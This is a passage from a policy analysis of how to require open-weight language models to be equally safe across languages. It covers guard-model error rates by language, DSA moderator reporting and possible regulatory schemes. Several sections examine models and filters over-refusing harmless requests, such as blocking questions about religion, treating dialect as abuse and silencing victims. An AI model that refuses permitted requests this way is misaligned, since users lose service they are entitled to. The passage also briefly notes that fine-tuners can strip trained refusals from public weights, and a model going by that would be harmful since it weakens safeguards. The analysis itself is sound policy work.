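Shortening the list of languages that an open-weight model officially supports may change little for users. Peppin and colleagues observe that the French developer Mistral claims to support only a handful of languages, yet multilingual users rely on its models more than on some built specifically for many languages. If a duty applied only to listed languages, a developer could escape it by deleting Khmer from the list, while Khmer speakers went on using the model unprotected. To stop the model from working in Khmer, the developer would have to remove Khmer text from the training data or train the model to refuse Khmer. Either would take some effort, and older copies would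 still work.

One reply to the objection is to phase in the duty. Lucas and colleagues would start with about 20 languages in which many people already use AI. This reduces the pressure to drop languages, but it only partly satisfies the fairness argument because most of the world's languages would still have to wait.

Protecting more languages may also take less work than the objection assumes. For Aya 101, Cohere used safety context distillation, in which a model learns safe replies to harmful requests from another model's demonstrations. Peppin and colleagues report that this reduced harmful replies by 78–89%, as judged by human experts, and describe the method as relatively straightforward. They are assessing their own organisation's model, but the result suggests that a model can cover many languages and still receive substantial safety training.

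Lucas and colleagues cite the same result to support a different conclusion. They argue that safety training after pretraining is inadequate for low-resource languages, partly because the reward models that score replies during training are only 49–50% accurate in those languages, no better than chance. They present safety context distillation as a pretraining method that avoids this problem. But Peppin and colleagues describe it as teaching a model when to refuse, which can happen after pretraining. The Aya result therefore gives developers more hope of repairing an existing model than Lucas and colleagues allow.

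### Imposing foreign norms

A duty to make models equally safe in every language could spread one country's idea of safety to everyone else. An American company might translate its rules into 100 languages and train its models to refuse whatever those rules forbid. Lucas and colleagues discuss this charge of cultural imperialism and partly share the concern. They object even to the cheap remedy of translating messages into English for screening, because it makes English the language for automated judgments of everyone's speech.

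They answer the charge by separating global harms from local ones. Universal rules would cover only global harms, such as child sexual abuse material and instructions for weapons. Communities would define local harms, such as caste-based slurs, and could also say which requests a model should not refuse. Peppin and colleagues describe how Cohere tried a version of this distinction by paying native speakers of eight languages, including Hindi, Serbian and Filipino, to write harmful requests and label each harm as global or local. Banerjee and colleagues also want communities to define harm, and warn that a model can behave in culturally harmful ways even when its toxicity scores look acceptable.

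Myanmar provides some evidence against the objection. The people BSR consulted wanted Facebook to enforce its rules and give more guidance on what they meant locally, and did not generally reject the rules as foreign. The UN mission urged all social media platforms in the country to base moderation on international human rights law, which belongs to no single company or country (reproduced in Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report*). That standard would in some cases be less restrictive than an American company's rules, because Facebook can remove some posts that international law protects, as Human Rights Myanmar notes.

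If a community has a say in what counts as harm, someone has to decide who speaks for it. Myanmar's authorities denied that the Rohingya existed as a group and rejected the name. If a developer had let the government or the majority define harm in Burmese, its model might have refused to use the word "Rohingya" while repeating slurs against them. Freedom House, a human rights organisation cited by Lucas and colleagues, counts at least 22 countries that require automated moderation to remove speech their governments dislike. A universal minimum standard can therefore protect minorities from their neighbours as well as everyone from weapons.

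Even sincere consultation may reach very few people. Peppin and colleagues acknowledge that a handful of annotators often produce most of the data for a language, so a French dataset may reflect France and neglect Senegal or Québec. Aya began with 35 volunteers for Burmese, who withdrew when civil war broke out. The communities most at risk from a model may be the least able to help define its rules. Some may also prefer not to take part, and Lucas and colleagues argue that a right to participate must include a right to refuse.

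### Silencing the people a filter should protect

A developer under pressure to reduce harmful replies in a language it understands poorly may simply block more. Its model or filter could then refuse questions about religion, treat dialect as abuse, and prevent people from describing harm done to them. BSR raised a similar concern that Facebook could remove posts exposing human rights violations along with posts encouraging them.

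Sabadin and colleagues argue that systems both block harmless messages and miss harmful ones because they judge messages by their wording more than by what the messages do. In October 2026 they published tests of five freely available systems, ranging from a list of offensive words to large guard models, in 11 languages. Native-speaking experts wrote or checked the test sentences. The harmless sentences resembled hate speech, for example by quoting a hateful remark to condemn it, while the hateful ones contained no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The table shows two guard models' error rates on each kind.

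| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hateful missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2 | 8.6 | 60.7 | 0.7 |
| German | 31.0 | 15.9 | 65.4 | 5.5 |
| Arabic | 28.7 | 63.4 | 69.0 | 15.9 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9 | 77.1 | 56.7 | 40.0 |

The guard model PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and missed more hateful ones in Arabic than in any language except Hindi. Arabic speakers would therefore have more of their harmless speech blocked than most other users, while getting less protection from hate speech. Native speakers judged the Arabic sentences much more accurately, so the errors were mostly due to the model rather than the difficulty of the sentences.

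Both guards missed more hateful sentences and flagged fewer harmless ones in Hindi than in any other language, so a regulator that looked only at excessive blocking would wrongly conclude that Hindi speakers got the best treatment.

A larger guard model improved hate speech detection more in English than in Arabic or Hindi. When Sabadin and colleagues replaced a small Qwen3Guard with the 8-billion-parameter version, the chance of ranking a hateful sentence above a harmless one rose from 73% to 84% in English and from 55% to 59% in Arabic, but stayed at 54% in Hindi. Guessing would score 50%. This evidence suggests that a developer who waited for better models to make safety equal across languages would first see the gap widen.

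All three researchers are connected with Tuteliq, a company that detects harmful behaviour in online conversations, and they declare this commercial interest in their conclusion. The guard models are meant to screen requests to a language model, but the researchers tested them on a different task, and none of the 11 languages is low-resource. The absolute error rates may therefore be a poor guide to how a clinic's guard would perform. The differences between languages are harder to dismiss, since the tests used the same kinds of sentence in every language.

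The findings are a stronger argument against crude filters than against equal safety. A developer that reduces harmful replies in Arabic by refusing more innocent questions makes its model less useful and may not gain much protection. Lucas and colleagues want developers to publish how often their models refuse harmless requests in each language, alongside how often safeguards fail, and to have fluent speakers check both figures.

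Affected people may also accept more blocking than outsiders expect. Most of the people BSR consulted in Myanmar worried more about their safety than about Facebook removing too much. One said they were dealing with cases "where lives are at risk". Others disagreed, and someone using a model for homework would have less reason to accept extra blocking. With open weights, a deployer can partly accommodate these differences by adjusting or replacing a guard that blocks too much, which no Facebook user in Myanmar could do. Refusals trained into the weights are harder to loosen, and a small clinic may have to accept the balance the developer chose.

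## What a duty covering every language could require

A legislature that accepted the fairness argument would still have to decide which languages its law covered and what the law required in each. "Every language" could mean all of the roughly 7,000 living languages, those a model can use fluently, those its developer advertises, or those in which many people use it. The duty could range from publishing a list of the languages tested to stopping the model from answering in untested languages.

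### What "every" could mean

A hard case would be a hypothetical language with a million speakers. They use it at home, on local radio and in voice messages but seldom write it, and nobody has written a safety test in it.

If the law covered all living languages, the developer would have to create a test. Suppose two speakers split the writing of 217 requests, at ten minutes per request, and then both read all the model's replies, at a minute per reply. At $18 an hour, the rate the SEA-Guard team paid, they would earn about $780 in total. The same work in 7,000 languages would cost about $5.5 million, which the largest developers could afford. Finding 14,000 suitable people would be much harder, especially for languages with no agreed spelling or only a few elderly speakers. A model would also produce nonsense in most of these languages, so the developer would learn little about its safety.

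A duty limited to languages the model can use fluently would apply where people are most likely to understand a dangerous answer and believe it. The developer could not escape it by shortening a list of languages. But somebody would have to measure fluency, and no fluency test exists for the invented language either. A rough check might be enough, such as asking the model to translate 50 everyday sentences and having two speakers mark the results. The law would also need a cut-off date, because a model can become fluent in a language after release. A fine-tuner can add a language, and Google DeepMind's Kalamang test showed that a deployer can add one with half a grammar book.

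A duty covering only the languages a developer advertises would be the easiest to enforce, since the list is public. The invented language would almost certainly not be on it, so the duty would not protect its speakers even if the model worked well in that language. Much also depends on how a company words its claim. Kroet (2024) reported that TikTok had no moderators for Maltese or Irish, although the company claimed to cover at least one official language of each EU member state. Both could be true, because English is an official language in Malta and Ireland. Similarly, a developer that had tested only in English could claim to cover Kenya, where English is also an official language.

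A threshold based on actual users would put the work where it protects the most people. A company that hosts its own model can count its users, but an open-weight developer would have to guess from the number of speakers or the traffic on its own hosted version, whose users may be nothing like a clinic's patients. Low use can also result from neglect. If a model works badly in the invented language, few people will use it in that language, so the developer will never have to improve it.

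A law could avoid choosing a single reading by requiring more work in some languages than in others. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, suggests three tiers. Developers would test fully in a set of high-priority languages, chosen partly by number of speakers and variety of scripts, and have a basic ability to test in others. Low-resource languages would get a safety floor and some research funding. The brief concerns AI help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

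Testing some languages less thoroughly than others could greatly reduce the number of replies needed. Suppose a developer sends 774 requests in each of 20 languages (enough to find a five-point gap), 217 in each of 80 more, and 14 in each of another 400. It would collect 38,440 replies, compared with 387,000 if it tested all 500 languages at the top level. The invented language would get 14 requests, which a speaker could write in an afternoon. Those 14 requests would expose a near-total failure to refuse, but a developer whose model passed could not claim to know how the model handles questions about medicines.

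### Six duties of different strength

The first and lightest duty in the table, "Help others repair," means giving fine-tuners the material they need, such as the developer's safety policy and examples of refusals.

| Duty | Who could carry it out | Main cost | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose what was tested | Developer or fine-tuner | A few hours of writing | Stays true of the original file, but copies may circulate without it |
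| Warn about untested languages | Anyone in the chain | Little, apart from translation | Works only if each organisation passes the warning on |
| Test | Anyone with the weights | Fluent readers in each language | Each altered version needs a new test |
| Help others repair | Mainly the developer | Reviewing material before publication | Lasts, because others keep the material |
| Repair | Developer most thoroughly, others in part | Examples, training and new tests | Reaches only new downloads, and fine-tuning can undo it |
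| Refuse to operate in untested languages | Developer through training, deployer with a filter | Loss of a useful service | A fine-tuner can remove the refusals, and a deployer can remove the filter |

A duty to disclose should cover what a developer has not tested as well as the results of what it has. A developer can easily write "Safety tested in English only", and the Swahili charity would have learned what it needed to know from that line. Where a developer has tested more languages, the Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting results by language, dialect and type of harm, along with how often human raters disagreed, rather than one combined score. The Forum would keep the test requests private.

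Developers may object that publishing weak results shows wrongdoers which language to use. That is a reasonable concern for a closed model, but with open weights, a determined wrongdoer can run the test or train the refusals away. Withholding the results of an open-weight model therefore mostly keeps them from charities and clinics that would have used them to protect people.

Warnings in a model card reach organisations but not patients, who need a separate warning. The clinics could begin each conversation with a sentence in Swahili advising patients to ask a nurse about doses. A developer could instead train the model to add such a warning whenever it answers in an untested language, but the model might do this unreliably in the languages where patients need it.

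Publishing refusal examples to help others repair a model's safeguards has an unusual advantage for open-weight models, because the examples remain useful however the weights are changed. A fine-tuner can translate them, add them to its own training data and reuse them on the next model. However, some examples would contain requests about weapons that a developer should not publish.

The duty to refuse requests in untested languages would do the most damage, because speakers of those languages would lose the model completely. It would also be hard to apply, since a filter would have to identify the language of a short message, and many Kenyans mix Swahili and English in one sentence. A narrower rule could forbid only advice on risky subjects, such as drug doses, in those languages. But the model would then have to recognise a question about doses in a language it has not been tested in.

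### How social media companies report by language

EU law already makes some technology companies publish figures for each language. The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 42, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 42 DSA*, these platforms must report twice a year how many people moderate content in each relevant official language of the member states. They must also describe the moderators' linguistic expertise and give accuracy indicators for each official language.

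The table shows how many moderators four companies reported for some of these languages. The figures for Meta, TikTok and YouTube come from the *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA* by INACH, a network of organisations against online hate, which compared reports from December 2024 to February 2025. X's figures come from its *DSA Transparency Report* and count moderators by primary language. A dash means the company listed no moderators for that language.

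| Language | Meta | TikTok | YouTube | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3,110 | 531 | 543 | 15 |
| German | 470 | 532 | 250 | 69 |
| Italian | 427 | 290 | 175 | 1 |
| Bulgarian | 55 | 38 | 22 | 1 |
| Latvian | 4 | 22 | 11 | – |
| Maltese | 1 | – | – | – |

Moderator counts by language are easy to understand and hard to explain away. Meta had one Maltese reviewer for Facebook and Instagram together, and 1,117 of X's 1,275 moderators worked primarily in English. A model card that listed "Maltese: 0 safety requests, 0 fluent reviewers" would be just as clear.

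But staff numbers can mislead unless they are compared with the amount of work. Meta's Spanish reviewers, for example, also serve Latin America. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares numbers of moderators with the volume of posts, which gives a different picture of X. According to The Media Leader, X had one moderator for about 92,000 Bulgarian posts a day and a similar number for Italian, in which people posted 78 times as much. The paper reports that Bulgarian had more moderators than English in proportion to its content, although the staff table alone would have made it look like one of the most neglected languages.

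Even a language with many moderators may not have enough. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates that the moderators Twitter reported in 2023 could have reviewed about 1% of hateful posts in Spanish and 25% in German. Twitter's DSA filing did not include Turkish or Indonesian, which are not official EU languages, so the same estimate was not possible for them. A rule for AI models that covered only official EU languages would include Maltese but not Swahili.

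The accuracy figures are the closest equivalent to a refusal rate, but what they cover depends heavily on how errors are defined. X measured its possible errors by counting appeals against its removals and how many succeeded, broken down by country. If nobody at X noticed a hateful post in Latvian, there was no removal to appeal, so the figures left out the mistake. A developer that reported only wrongly refused requests would similarly leave out its dangerous answers.

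A newer reporting template partly addresses this. Maynard, who combined the reports of 33 services for the second half of 2025, describes fields for precision and recall by language. Precision is the share of flagged posts that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system caught. For a model, the refusal rates for harmless and harmful requests would serve a similar purpose. Companies used different file formats, labels and categories until the common template replaced them, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). A law on language safety would save years by setting its template at the start.

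Publishing figures does not oblige a company to improve them. TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024 and 3,738 two years later, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). The company may have replaced some moderators with software, and only accuracy figures for each language could show whether users were worse off.

A platform can report on what happens in its service every day, but an open-weight developer would have to report on the model at release, stating which languages it tested, with how many requests, who read the replies and what they found.

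### The New Delhi commitment

AI companies have made a weak promise about languages. On 19 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit, India's technology minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. One of the two commitments is called "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". According to the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), organisations and governments will work together on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for testing in "under-represented languages and cultural contexts", with flexibility in how they test.

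The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the signatories, along with the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. It names no Chinese company, although many regional models, including recent versions of SEA-LION, start from Alibaba's Qwen.

The commitment is voluntary, and its stated aim is for AI to work effectively across languages. A company could arguably honour it by testing how well a model translates Hausa without sending it any harmful requests. Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) notes that the announcement did not specify the timetable, the measures of success or who would provide oversight. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary reporting framework that began with the G7 countries.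 The only deadline it mentions is for the usage data, which is due by the next summit. If companies broke that data down by language, it could help to identify languages with many users, but it would leave out private copies of open-weight models.

In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcome the commitment as a clear but nonbinding requirement to test in many languages. They worry that it could become a box-ticking exercise, and want companies to publish detailed results regularly and give independent testers access without legal threats. Open weights already solve much of the access problem, because a university can download the model and test it.

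They also want tests to suit how and where a model is used. A health test translated from English may hardly mention tuberculosis, which is far more common in India than in most Western countries. For the Samiksha test set, Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project worked with Indian community health workers, who knew which words patients use and how long they want answers to be. Nurses at the Swahili-speaking clinics could have helped in the same way, and would probably have thought of leftover medicines.

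The Frontier Model Forum's July brief cites the commitment and is the most concrete response so far, but it covers only weapons and cyberattacks. Meanwhile, three signatories have released open-weight models without giving safety results by language in the model card (Gemma 4) or the announcement (Muse Spark Open and Ergo). The companies may have run such tests privately, but if so, they have not yet shared the results with the people who build on their models.

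### Three complete schemes

A full scheme has to specify which languages it covers, what duties apply, and who performs them. The three schemes below are invented examples, though two borrow from existing practice.

Under full developer responsibility, the developer tests the model in every language in which it can hold a conversation, fixes serious safety gaps before release and publishes the test results. The developer is responsible for weaknesses in the weights it releases, but not for later changes to them.

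A narrower duty would require the developer to do the same work only for the languages it advertises. Anyone who fine-tunes the model for another language, or opens a service in one, would be responsible for safety in that language. Meta's clause on unsupported languages already divides the work this way for Llama. The hypothetical scheme would make this division law and require the developer to share its refusal examples.

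With shared public testing, a publicly funded body maintains tests in many languages, runs them on popular open-weight models and publishes the scores. It needs no permission because it can download the weights. The Frontier Model Forum has called for similar shared testing infrastructure, with government AI safety institutes bringing together native-speaking experts. The forum represents companies that would save money if taxpayers paid for testing, but society as a whole could save money too. As a made-up example, suppose a good test costs $10,000 per language. One body could cover 200 languages for $2 million, while 15 developers doing much the same work separately would spend $30 million.

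| | Full developer responsibility | Responsibility by advertised list | Shared public testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Developer | Developer for listed languages, whoever adds a language for the rest | Taxpayers |
| Invented language with a million speakers | Covered if the model is fluent in it | Not covered until somebody adds it | Covered if the public body chooses it |
| Who must repair a weakness | Developer | Developer, or whoever adds the language | Nobody |
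| Who checks after fine-tuning | Nobody | Fine-tuner | The public body, if someone submits the new version |
| Easiest way to avoid the burden | Make the model worse in small languages, or keep the weights private | Shorten the list | Ignore the scores |

Full responsibility would in principle protect the most languages, but it would also give developers the strongest reason to stop supporting some of them. It would burden small developers most, because a university that released a fluent multilingual model would have to run the same tests as Google. A workable version would have to scale the duty with the developer's size.

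Making developers responsible only for the languages they list is fairer to a developer that promises little, but it leaves people unprotected when they use a language nobody has formally added. A company may launch a service in English and find speakers of the invented language using it. Nobody advertised or chose to add that language, so the duty has not passed to anyone. Legislators could close this gap by making a deployer responsible for a language once its logs show regular use of it.

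A public body has a different weakness, because it depends on governments. An institute in Myanmar, for example, might never have tested for slurs against the Rohingya. A public body also has to keep its test requests secret, or developers could train their models to pass. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum recommends protecting test sets and replacing them regularly. But because of this secrecy, a charity couldn't run the official test on its own server. It would have to send its version of the model to the public body and wait, possibly for months, while clinics were asking for it.

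### What would have changed for the patient

In the Swahili example, the outcome under each scheme depends on whether the weakness was in the original weights or came from the charity's training. It also depends on whether the test included questions about medicines, because a test covering only crime and weapons could have missed the problem.

If the test had included them, a developer with full responsibility would have found a weakness in the original weights and had to repair it before release. The patient would then have had a better chance of being told to see a nurse, although repairs in low-resource languages often leave many failures. If the charity's training had removed the safeguard instead, the scheme would have changed nothing for the patient, because the developer would have met its duty and nobody would have had to test the version the clinics installed.

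If responsibility depended on the list and Swahili was on it, the developer would have had to repair the original weights, and the charity would have had no duty unless the law also covered fine-tuning in listed languages. The charity's version could then become less safe simply because the developer had promised more, which is an odd result. A sensible law would require a test after any substantial fine-tuning in a language.

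If Swahili was not on the list, the charity would have had to test the model before and after its own training. It would probably have found the dangerous answers, whatever their source, and might have fixed them using the developer's refusal examples. If it lacked the money or skill to do so, it might have withdrawn the model, leaving the patient with no answer by text message. No answer is safer than a dangerous dose if a nurse is available within a day or two, but much less clearly so if the patient would have taken the tablets anyway.

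Shared public testing would have let the charity compare models by their Swahili scores before training one. Small models differ widely in how often they decline harmful requests in Swahili, so starting with the safer model would have given the patient a better chance of a safe answer at no extra cost. But if the charity had then accidentally made that model less safe and never submitted its own version for testing, the clinics would have seen the original model's good score and wrongly trusted the charity's version.
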